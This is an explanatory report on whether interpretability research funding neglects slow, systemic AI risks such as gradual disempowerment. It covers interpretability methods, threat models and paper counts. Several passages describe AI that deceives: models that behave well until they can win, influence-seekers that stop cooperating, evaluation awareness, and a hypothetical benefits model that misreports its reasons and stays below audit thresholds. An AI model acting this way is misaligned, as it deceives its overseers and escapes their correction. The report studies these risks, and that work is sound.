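# Does interpretability funding neglect slow, systemic AI risks?

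## What interpretability research is, and what slow, systemic AI risk means

Interpretability research explains how an AI model behaves by examining the computation inside it. It is one of the largest areas of technical work on AI safety, and much of its appeal is the hope of catching a dangerous model before it can act. Some researchers expect catastrophe to come more slowly, as institutions hand more of their work to AI until people have little say left. They doubt that understanding individual models would prevent this. Others reply that nobody can oversee institutions run on AI without first understanding the AI.

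In this report, interpretability funding neglects slow, systemic risk if the next dollar would do more good in system-level work than in model-level work. Model-level work is about a single AI model, while system-level work is about a market, an institution, a population of AI systems or a whole society. A small budget for system-level work does not alone establish neglect, since a field may be small because nobody has found useful work to do in it.

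### What researchers find inside a model, and how they read it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input. For example, if a single unit of the network has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 4, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, which is its activation. With the same weights and the inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −2. A common rule turns negative sums into zero, so the activation is 0.

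A large language model has billions of weights, and each of its layers passes on a list of thousands of activations for every fragment of text. Such a list is a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so one can talk about directions in that space. Weights and activations together are the model's internals. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. The text a model produces is its output, including the reasoning many models write before they answer. Monitoring that reasoning is a different method of oversight from interpretability, and for some purposes competes with it.

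A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect inputs for which they already know the answer, record the activation vector *h* that each input produces, and fit a vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Researchers did something similar with AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, and could see when in training the network picked up various human chess concepts. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Segerie (2023) objected that they looked only for concepts that an ordinary chess engine already contained, and so learned no new chess. Probes in general also have the limit that a successful one shows that the information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

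Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the size of the change. One early experiment used a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with the cheese and for the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference from the network's activations as it ran. The mouse then largely ignored the cheese. Segerie found the experiment promising but wondered whether steering counts as interpretability or is just a new way to tinker with a model.

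Both tools need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to produce the list of things worth looking for. It responds to an awkward fact about neural networks, which researchers call superposition: a network seems to store more concepts than it has units and to spread each concept over many of them, so that reading the units one at a time gives a muddle. The autoencoder is a second network that takes in the first one's activations, re-expresses them as a much longer list of features *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training minimises

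‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector. The first term punishes bad reconstructions and the second punishes using many features at once, so only a few are active on any given input. People, or other models, then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. The best-known example is a feature that Anthropic found in its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024, which was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Naming a feature does not settle what it is for. As Segerie noted, a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising dangerous objects.

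### Mechanistic and applied interpretability

Researchers use the same tools for two different aims. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to reverse-engineer a model into parts and describe how the parts produce its behaviour. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most ambitious version of this aim, which is a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as the pseudocode programmers use to sketch an algorithm.

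A 2022 study examined how GPT-2 small, a language model tiny by today's standards, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary", and the researchers traced which parts of the network detect that John has already appeared twice and copy the other name. Explaining this one word took a great deal of work, and Segerie observed that the explanation still left open why those two names were the candidates. In another project of that period, on a network with only two layers, researchers refined their explanation four times and could account for 86% of the model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Researchers have continued to pursue such explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what remained unsolved, and its co-authors came from Anthropic,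 Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and many other institutions.

Applied interpretability, which its advocates often call pragmatic, starts with a concrete safety problem, uses whatever partial understanding helps solve it, and judges success by measured results. For example, a probe that flags requests for help with a weapon is an applied success if it catches more of them than a filter that uses only the text, even if nobody can explain how the model represents weapons. A mechanistic researcher would treat the same probe as a starting point for investigating that representation.

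Some people doubt that the two ambitions can coexist. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once work on internals has to beat methods that ignore internals, the projects that survive are those that do, whether or not anybody understands more as a result. The distinction also matters to funders, because they can tell within months whether applied work was worth the money, while a complete account of a model is worth most if somebody finishes it.

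### Abrupt takeover and gradual disempowerment

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a catastrophe would happen. Much of the disagreement over interpretability comes from people having different threat models in mind.

In an abrupt takeover, AI systems seize control in a short time. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. In many versions, the system first deceives people by behaving well until it expects to win. This picture draws people to interpretability because a model that behaves well in order to be trusted produces the same outputs, for the time being, as one that deserves trust, so any difference between them is in their internals. Segerie doubts that interpretability can find deception, but described detecting it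 as generally the main motivation for the field.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an explicit contrast to abrupt takeover. It requires no sudden jump in what AI can do and no AI that plots to gain power. By "disempowered" they mean that humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder form of the economic scenario, people stay well off, perhaps richer than before, but have less and less say in decisions. In the severe form, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe because they expect the loss to be permanent, and they think it could end in extinction. This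 is a forecast based on an argument about incentives. The paper's own figures show no such decline yet in the American economy, where labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

People on all sides of this debate use the word "systemic", but with different meanings. In this report, systemic risk means risk that arises from interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions, not from one faulty model. Kulveit and colleagues use the word this way in their subtitle.

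Some systemic risks unfold quickly. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and to one another, and stocks lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. A slow risk can also come from a single system, since one deceptive model could in principle spend years acquiring influence before it did anything alarming. Gradual disempowerment is both slow and systemic, which is why it has become the standard example of what interpretability might miss.

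*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning, mentions the Flash Crash. It also has a section on "systemic safety", its term for research that uses machine learning to make the surroundings of AI systems safer. The section covers two projects. The first is to improve cyberdefence with models that detect intruders or patch insecure code. The second is to help political leaders and military commanders make better decisions, using models that forecast events or raise overlooked considerations. The second project matters because a dependable technology can still be dangerous in the wrong hands or at the wrong moment, as nuclear weapons were during the Cold War.

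This overlaps only loosely with systemic risk, through a shared concern for institutions. A better forecasting tool might help a government notice that citizens are losing influence, or it might give the government another reason to leave decisions to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow that tools for auditing AI companies' models could become part of systemic safety if they helped regulators. By that standard, some interpretability research would qualify, and a grant labeled "systemic safety" might pay for purely model-level work.

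"Systemic risk" is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act. Article 3(65) ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 covers how individual models are classified. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can also designate models below this threshold.

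Some of the harms legislators had in mind are social. Recital 110 of the Act lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among its examples. But the procedure starts from one model and its developer. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are always to assess four risks, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. A developer can test a model for all four without studying any institution, and loss of control includes the scenario that people usually contrast with slow, systemic risk. So a company may report heavy spending on systemic risk in the EU's sense while spending almost nothing on the slow, systemic kind.

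### How the dispute arose

The slow scenario is older than the complaint about interpretability. Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 on LessWrong, a website where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. The post describes a possible gradual slide in which society pursues whatever it can easily measure, and a breakdown in which influence-seeking AI systems fail together. Christiano called these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. The post did not criticize where research money went.

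Three years later, *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) gathered the reasons people gave for thinking that the research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nanda, then at Anthropic, counted 19 reasons, though the list now has 20. Most concern a single model and the people who build it. Developers could audit a finished model before release, look specifically for deception, stop a training run that was going wrong, or reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons.

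A few entries have broader aims. Rival developers might find it easier to trust each other if they could inspect one another's systems. Companies might come to expect an inspection before any release, and regulators could write better rules if they had tools to check compliance. Clear examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive could help win support for a slowdown. Another entry, "microscope AI", is the idea that people might study what a model has learned and then do the task themselves, without deploying the model as an agent. This entry comes closest to an answer to gradual disempowerment, since it would leave people doing the work, though Nanda offered it as a way to avoid dangerous agents.

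Nanda also had a small discussion group rate the 19 reasons. Help for other alignment research ranked highest, followed by auditing for deception. The bottom three were microscope AI, regulation and, in last place, coordination between developers. These ratings are weak evidence, since Nanda described them as off-the-cuff and asked readers not to take them seriously. Still, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* shows that interpretability researchers had thought about institutions, though only in entries of a sentence or two.

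Segerie published a critique of the list in August 2023. Most of it is about whether interpretability can do what its supporters hope, but one passage covers risks that would remain even if the field succeeded completely, including Christiano's slow scenario. Segerie conceded that nobody had claimed interpretability would remove these risks, and admitted to erring toward overly strong claims so that readers would argue back.

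"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., January 2025) named the slow scenario and gave a much fuller argument for it. The paper also dropped Christiano's condition, arguing that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment. That claim covers all alignment methods, of which interpretability is only one. In 2025 and 2026, part of the interpretability field moved from seeking complete explanations to applied work, so criticism of the earlier goal no longer applies to all of the field's work.

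Few authors make the full argument in one place that interpretability takes money that slow, systemic risks need more. Parts of it are spread across papers, forum posts and comments. Segerie remarked in 2023 that there was little writing on interpretability as an overall strategy for reducing existential risk. In a later comment on the list, Nanda answered Segerie in one sentence, mostly endorsing the replies that two other researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, had already given.

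## Which slow catastrophes depend on what happens inside a model

Examining AI models may help prevent some kinds of slow catastrophe but not others. If AI systems gain influence by deceiving people, a good enough examination might reveal the deception. But there may be nothing wrong inside the models to find if people lose influence because honest, obedient AI systems do every job more cheaply. Writers on the subject describe both kinds of catastrophe, sometimes in the same essay.

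### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on six claims:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
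3. As AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If enough of them drift away from what people want, especially at the same time, people end up disempowered.

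Much of the argument rests on the idea that people have influence over any system that depends on them. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

People influence the economy through the wages they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money from work, so companies make what people want without being ordered to. If AI does the work, households lose their wages, strikes lose their force, and companies have less reason to cater to customers with little money. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the complex work too. They also expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't. The effect could begin before AI can do the work, because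 people have less reason to spend years learning a job they expect AI to take.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, are the nearest thing to evidence of what happens when this need weakens. They tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. The comparison may understate the problem, since an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Elections could continue under such a government, but politicians might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and interpret existing ones.

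Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave an extreme example on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He described the Cathars, a Christian sect, as rejecting both violence and sex. Once AI systems write, recommend and pass on ideas, an idea can spread without benefiting its human audience. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users' posted conversations with it and newspaper articles about it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that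 spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the economy, culture and the state to keep each other in check only moves the problem from one to another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes, which would shift leverage from citizens to the government. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that profit lobbying for more automation, much as tobacco companies used their money to shape policy and public attitudes.

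According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment depends on whether people can still challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, or could realistically regain that ability. Handing work to AI does not in itself disempower anyone, so an office could automate nearly all its work and still leave people in charge. Officials could also keep their formal authority long after it had stopped having any effect.

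### Christiano's two scenarios and Kasirzadeh's collapse

The slow scenario in Christiano's 2019 post starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure. A campaign can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages, but it can't learn in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so goals that are easy to measure displace the ones people care about. For instance, a police force sets out to reduce complaints and eventually does so by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. People notice and correct such problems for a while, but then the corrections become too complicated for people to work out and must themselves come from trial and error. Christiano thinks there may never be a clear moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

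In the post's other scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. Training selects for good performance, and a system that wants influence will perform well to get it. Christiano did not know how common such systems would be. Early on, they would make themselves useful and look harmless, and people could suppress them only by outthinking them. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. At that point the influence-seekers would stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or after a serious cyberattack. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

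In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared delegation on this scale to hiring 100 billion employees. People would struggle to reverse it because they would have nobody else to do the work and the new workforce could stop them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe has a single source, a misaligned superintelligence, whose effects quickly reach every part of society. An accumulative catastrophe has many sources, each of which does limited damage in one area. The damage adds up and interacts until society can no longer absorb shocks, and then a triggering event causes a collapse. The paper's example is set in 2040, after years of deepfakes, mass surveillance, hacked household devices and unemployment. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, distrust prevents a joint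 response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's collapse is a different ending from gradual disempowerment, though people often mention the two together. Everybody would notice the collapse, whereas the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe might look prosperous throughout. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why survivors could never rebuild.

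Examining models could help address some causes of this collapse, such as a model willing to help attack a power grid, but could do little about others, such as the loss of trust in institutions. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to study how social risks compound as closely as they study how a superintelligence might fail. The paper still cites interpretability as a method that has carried over from work on social risks to work on existential ones.

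### A benefits office that automates over ten years

Slow scenarios differ in what goes wrong. Models may hide something, or they may be slightly misaligned without seeking power. The result may also be bad even if every model does what its operator wants, or the harm may arise only when many systems interact. An invented example shows what someone examining the models would find in each case.

In a hypothetical case, a state office that decides who receives disability payments starts with 400 caseworkers. For the first three years, they use AI assistants to summarise files and draft decisions. By year six, an AI model decides routine claims and people handle the appeals. By year ten, models also decide the appeals and draft the rules that the legislature passes, while 20 officials remain to sign off on the models' work. The office is now faster and cheaper. It also refuses many people who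 would have qualified at the start, and neither claimants nor legislators have managed to change that.

The shift could begin while people are still making the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their decisions reflect different values from the ones people would have applied alone, important work moves away from human values. Discretion is also lost when AI replaces human officials, who, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, apply even rigid rules with some judgment. A caseworker might accept a late form from somebody who had been in hospital, but an AI system won't unless someone has built in that leniency.

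Suppose an examiner has complete access to every model's internals and far better tools than any that exist now. Today's researchers would also miss anything this examiner would miss.

### When a model hides something

Suppose the model misreports its reasons. It tells claimants that their medical evidence was too weak, when it actually refuses people it predicts won't appeal. It also keeps its refusal rate just below the level that would trigger an audit, and the office lets it decide appeals as well because of its good record.

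In this case, the examiner might find a direction in the model's activations that tracks how likely a claimant is to appeal. The examiner could remove that direction by steering and see whether the decisions change. Another part of the computation might track how close the office is to an audit. Together, these findings would show that the model's stated reasons are not the real reasons for its decisions, and the office could replace or retrain the model.

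An auditor without access to internals might discover some of this. They could submit the same medical file twice, once for a claimant with a history of appeals and once for a claimant without, and compare the decisions. That test fails if the model recognises the audit, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves well while it lasts. Access to internals is therefore most valuable when a model behaves differently under test, as one would expect of Christiano's influence-seekers. If AI systems do most of the examining, Christiano's warning applies to them too, because some of them may also be seeking influence.

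Even a successful examination would not explain why the office let a model judge appeals against its own decisions, or ensure that anyone acted on the results.

### When models are slightly misaligned

Next, suppose the model pursues something slightly different from what the office needs, without hiding anything or seeking power. The office trained it to close cases quickly and keep successful appeals rare. In training, long, intimidating refusal letters discouraged appeals, so it writes them. Both measures improve every year. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's slow scenario.

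The examiner would find that the model predicts how discouraging a letter will be and words it accordingly. They might also find that the model represents how badly a claimant needs the money, but that this hardly affects its decisions. These findings could be valuable because the office's own figures show only success. However, the activations cannot show that a low number of appeals is the wrong goal. Learning that requires finding out what happened to the people the office refused. Managers whose careers depend on the office's figures may not welcome the answer.

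*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that Tom Davidson posted in August 2025, identifies this kind of misalignment as the distinctive part of the threat model. Davidson thinks the other convincing versions amount to AI seeking power or power concentrating among a few humans. But Davidson doubts that mild misalignment would last. Companies would put millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment, and over several years those systems would probably either solve the problem or be so misaligned that they sabotaged the work. The second outcome is the familiar scenario of AI seeking power.

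Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may stop offering models that tell people unwelcome truths. Demand for research into what people are losing would then disappear. Davidson found this argument more convincing than expected, but still worried more about AI that seeks power. The benefits office example partly supports the argument. Even if a fix for mild misalignment existed, the managers would pay for it only if they saw falling appeals as a problem.

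### When every model does what its operator wants

Now suppose developers have solved alignment. Most of the state's revenue comes from taxes on AI companies, and disabled claimants, like most other people, have little economic or political weight. The legislature orders the office to cut its spending by 3% a year. The models comply and give their reasons honestly. After ten years, the budget is about 26% smaller. Claimants have AI assistants that write excellent appeals, and the office buys more computing power to answer them.

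The examiner would find models that follow their instructions and report their reasons accurately, and the office would rightly pass the inspection. Kulveit and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they call alignment insufficient. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that aligning every frontier AI system would, by itself, remove only one of several catastrophic risks.

On 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave clickbait as an example. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and creators know it is poor, but a creator who makes something better loses views. Giving every creator an obedient AI would not change that incentive.

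The examiner might still find something in the claimants' assistants. Duvenaud suggests that governments may not allow citizens to have AI that would help them organise effectively against the state. If the assistants hid such a restriction from their users, an examination might reveal it, even though the assistants would be doing exactly what the government wanted.

Davidson finds this version, in which everyone is disempowered even though alignment is solved, the hardest to believe, and considers the economic argument for it unconvincing as stated. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital and would receive the income that no longer went to workers. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could push those down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them heavily. Power would therefore concentrate among a few people, but humanity as a whole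 would not lose it. Davidson guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Jan Kulveit answered in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People may also have no say over money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has little control over the taxes. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded. The monarchy is still a good example of formal authority outlasting real power, though not of a peaceful decline.

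Another co-author of the paper objected in the comments that Davidson had treated the economy in isolation, although losses in one area can cause losses in another. Davidson partly agreed, accepting that culture could shift in favour of handing over power even if people stayed rich. The economic argument alone seems to show only that workers lose their income, not that owners lose control. This distinction matters less for the benefits office, because claimants lose their influence whether the legislature answers to a few rich owners or to nobody, and the examiner finds obedient models in both cases.

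### When the harm comes from interactions

In the remaining version, no agency wants to cut support and no model has an obvious defect. The bank's model lowers the credit rating of people who lose their benefit payments. The landlord's model rejects tenants with low ratings. The benefits office's model treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. Each rule is defensible on its own, but together they form a loop in which one mistaken refusal can lead to another.

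Suppose that each mistaken refusal has a 30% chance of leading, through the bank and the landlord, to another when the same person applies again. An initial 100 mistakes then lead to 30 more, then 9, and so on, for a total of about 143. If the chance is *g*, the total is 100/(1 − *g*), so if *g* rises to 90%, the total is 1,000. This could happen without any change to the benefits model, for example if the bank started to update its ratings more often.

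The examiner could supply some of the numbers by measuring how strongly each model responds to information from another. But *g* also depends on how the institutions share data and on how many other homes people can find, so somebody would have to follow claimants from one institution to the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks of this kind, in which nobody can trace the harm to a single agent. It draws on Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems are prone to fail even when each part seems to work as intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a faster version, in which interactions among AI systems suddenly destabilise financial markets or infrastructure without any one system pursuing a harmful goal.

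Some systemic problems are much easier to find by examining a model. If 40 states buy the same benefits model, they all get the same flaws. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that institutions may reinforce a bias across many cases by repeatedly relying on similar AI recommendations. A single examination could find that bias so that one update could correct it everywhere. The more a system consists of copies of one model, the more we can learn about the system from that model's internals.

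A real office could have several of these problems at once, and Christiano notes that there is no sharp line between a model whose target has stopped making sense and a model that isn't pursuing the target at all. An examination that found nothing wrong with the model could then help by directing suspicion towards the budget, the targets and the other agencies, but it could also do harm if officials took it as proof that the whole office was working well.

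### Whether the decline would stay gradual

All four versions of the story assume that the public puts up with ten years of this. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks such smooth declines are unlikely. Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out the social mechanisms by which people respond to a new technology. In Jedlička's reading, their feedback loops only make matters worse and their public is mostly passive. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters fought for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the people AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform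 global decline less plausible.

Jedlička predicts a possible sudden break, but it would come from society. People who believe that AI is approaching a decisive threshold may react strongly enough to redirect or stop its development before it gets there, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Jedlička does not claim that gradual scenarios require an AI to seize power, and even allows that disempowerment could proceed much as proponents of these scenarios describe for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

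The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail, and they don't estimate how strong the opposing forces are. Duvenaud has acknowledged that aligned AI would also help people see what was happening and coordinate, and that it is unclear which effect would be stronger. But the historical examples are inconclusive too. As Jedlička notes, the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct impact, and they lived in economies that still needed workers.

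Several accounts of gradual catastrophe include an abrupt step. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe needs a triggering event, and Christiano's influence-seekers eventually stop cooperating all at once. Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment would most likely lead to a faster loss of power, such as a coup, perhaps after AI had taken over much of the military, but he claims only that people could lose control without this faster step. If a model's hidden aims or loyalties drove the coup, someone examining the model could find them beforehand. But a few people could also carry out a coup with AI soldiers that simply followed orders. Examining those models would reveal only obedience, and the human soldiers who might have refused would no longer be there.

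Davidson concludes from the slow pace that much of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This depends on somebody noticing in time and still being able to reverse course. At the benefits office, there might be no particular day when anything went wrong. By year ten, the 20 remaining officials would have gone years without deciding a claim themselves. The legislature could still vote to bring back caseworkers, but it would have to find somebody who could train them, while neighbouring states kept their automated offices and spent less.

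## Where the money, papers and trainees go

More than a quarter of the AI safety papers at the main machine learning conferences are about interpretability, while about 3% cover groups of AI systems, policy or strategy. Money is much harder to trace, because the largest philanthropic funder publishes totals that combine interpretability with other technical work. Partial counts of papers, staff, trainee projects and grants exist, but they measure different things and can't be combined into a single percentage.

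### Papers at three conferences

The largest count covers all 55,794 papers that the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences accepted from 2019 to the summer of 2026. An AI model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class and assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects.

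| Subject | What it covers | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explaining behaviour from a model's internals | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their faults | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Blocking harmful requests and answers | 199 | 8.5% |
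| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and what to do about it | 8 | 0.3% |
| Seven other subjects | Includes monitoring, deception and tests for dangerous abilities | 179 | 7.7% |

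None of the 17 subjects is gradual or systemic risk, so a paper on gradual disempowerment could have been filed under policy, under strategy or outside the safety class. Multi-agent safety, policy and strategy together have 79 papers, about an eighth of the number on interpretability. Counting all 79 as system-level work is generous, since a policy paper may be about how regulators should test individual models.

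The classifier may also have missed system-level papers. The system-level count would equal the interpretability count only if it had missed 578 of them, or roughly one in 90 of the papers it placed outside the safety class. A model that reads only titles and abstracts could make that many mistakes, and the ethics class is an obvious place to look for them. But fairness papers at these conferences are mostly about whether a particular model or dataset treats some groups worse than others, which is model-level work. The explainability class probably also contains papers that examine model internals, so a better classification would add to both counts. It would probably still show a gap, though the ratio might no longer be eight to one.

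The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 and 999 so far in 2026, with NeurIPS still to come. Three quarters of all the safety papers date from the last two years. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, the early leader, in 2023.

### Why papers are a poor guide to effort

Much of the research on slow, systemic risk would have to come from economists, political scientists, historians and lawyers, who publish in journals, law reviews, books and think-tank reports. An economist studying whether governments become less answerable to citizens as tax revenue shifts from wages to capital would probably not submit the work to NeurIPS, where reviewers mostly expect experiments on machine learning systems or proofs about them. The conference count is good evidence that machine learning researchers rarely study system-level risk, but weak evidence about researchers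 in other fields. It also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much of the argument about gradual disempowerment has taken place.

Papers also differ greatly in cost. A doctoral student can write an interpretability paper using a small, freely available model and modest computing power. A study that follows people for several years after they lose their disability payments, including their dealings with banks and landlords, might cost as much as dozens of such papers and produce only one paper.

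Control shows the clearest mismatch between the number of conference papers and the amount of funding. The count includes nine control papers, or about one a year on average. Yet Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that helped pioneer the field.

The conference count also included a search of the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. There was a verified connection for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers that could be retrieved. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8.

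The specialists' share has been falling. They were involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026. These are minimum figures, because the search used a fixed list of organisations and could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Still, most of the growth seems to come from researchers with no tie to a safety funder. Many of them would probably keep working on interpretability even if every safety funder stopped paying for it.

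### Papers and staff by research agenda

A second count uses a different method and includes blog posts. It comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys technical AI safety every year with money from Coefficient Giving. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers went through a year of alignment preprints and all posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and spent about two hours on each entry. They warn that the survey mostly covers problems people can already write papers about.

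The section *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* divides interpretability into 14 agendas that list 202 papers in total. The whole review contains about 800 links, so interpretability makes up roughly a quarter of them, close to its share of conference papers. This comparison is rough because some links are not papers and a paper may appear under more than one agenda. The two counts also draw partly on the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

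Of the 202 papers, 44 are on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, and another 33 attempt to reverse-engineer models. Only three are listed under pragmatic interpretability. That figure understates applied work, because the reviewers list 15 papers on steering, 11 on monitoring concepts inside models and 11 on lie detectors under other headings. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also announced its change of direction only in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team had moved from reverse-engineering to applied work over the previous year, so papers from 2025 partly reflect earlier priorities.

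*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) also estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. The names beside that estimate include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so clearly not everyone listed works on it full-time. Arb Research estimates that far more people, over 500 "in some sense", are on teams that adjust models' behaviour by further training, which is routine product development at most AI companies.

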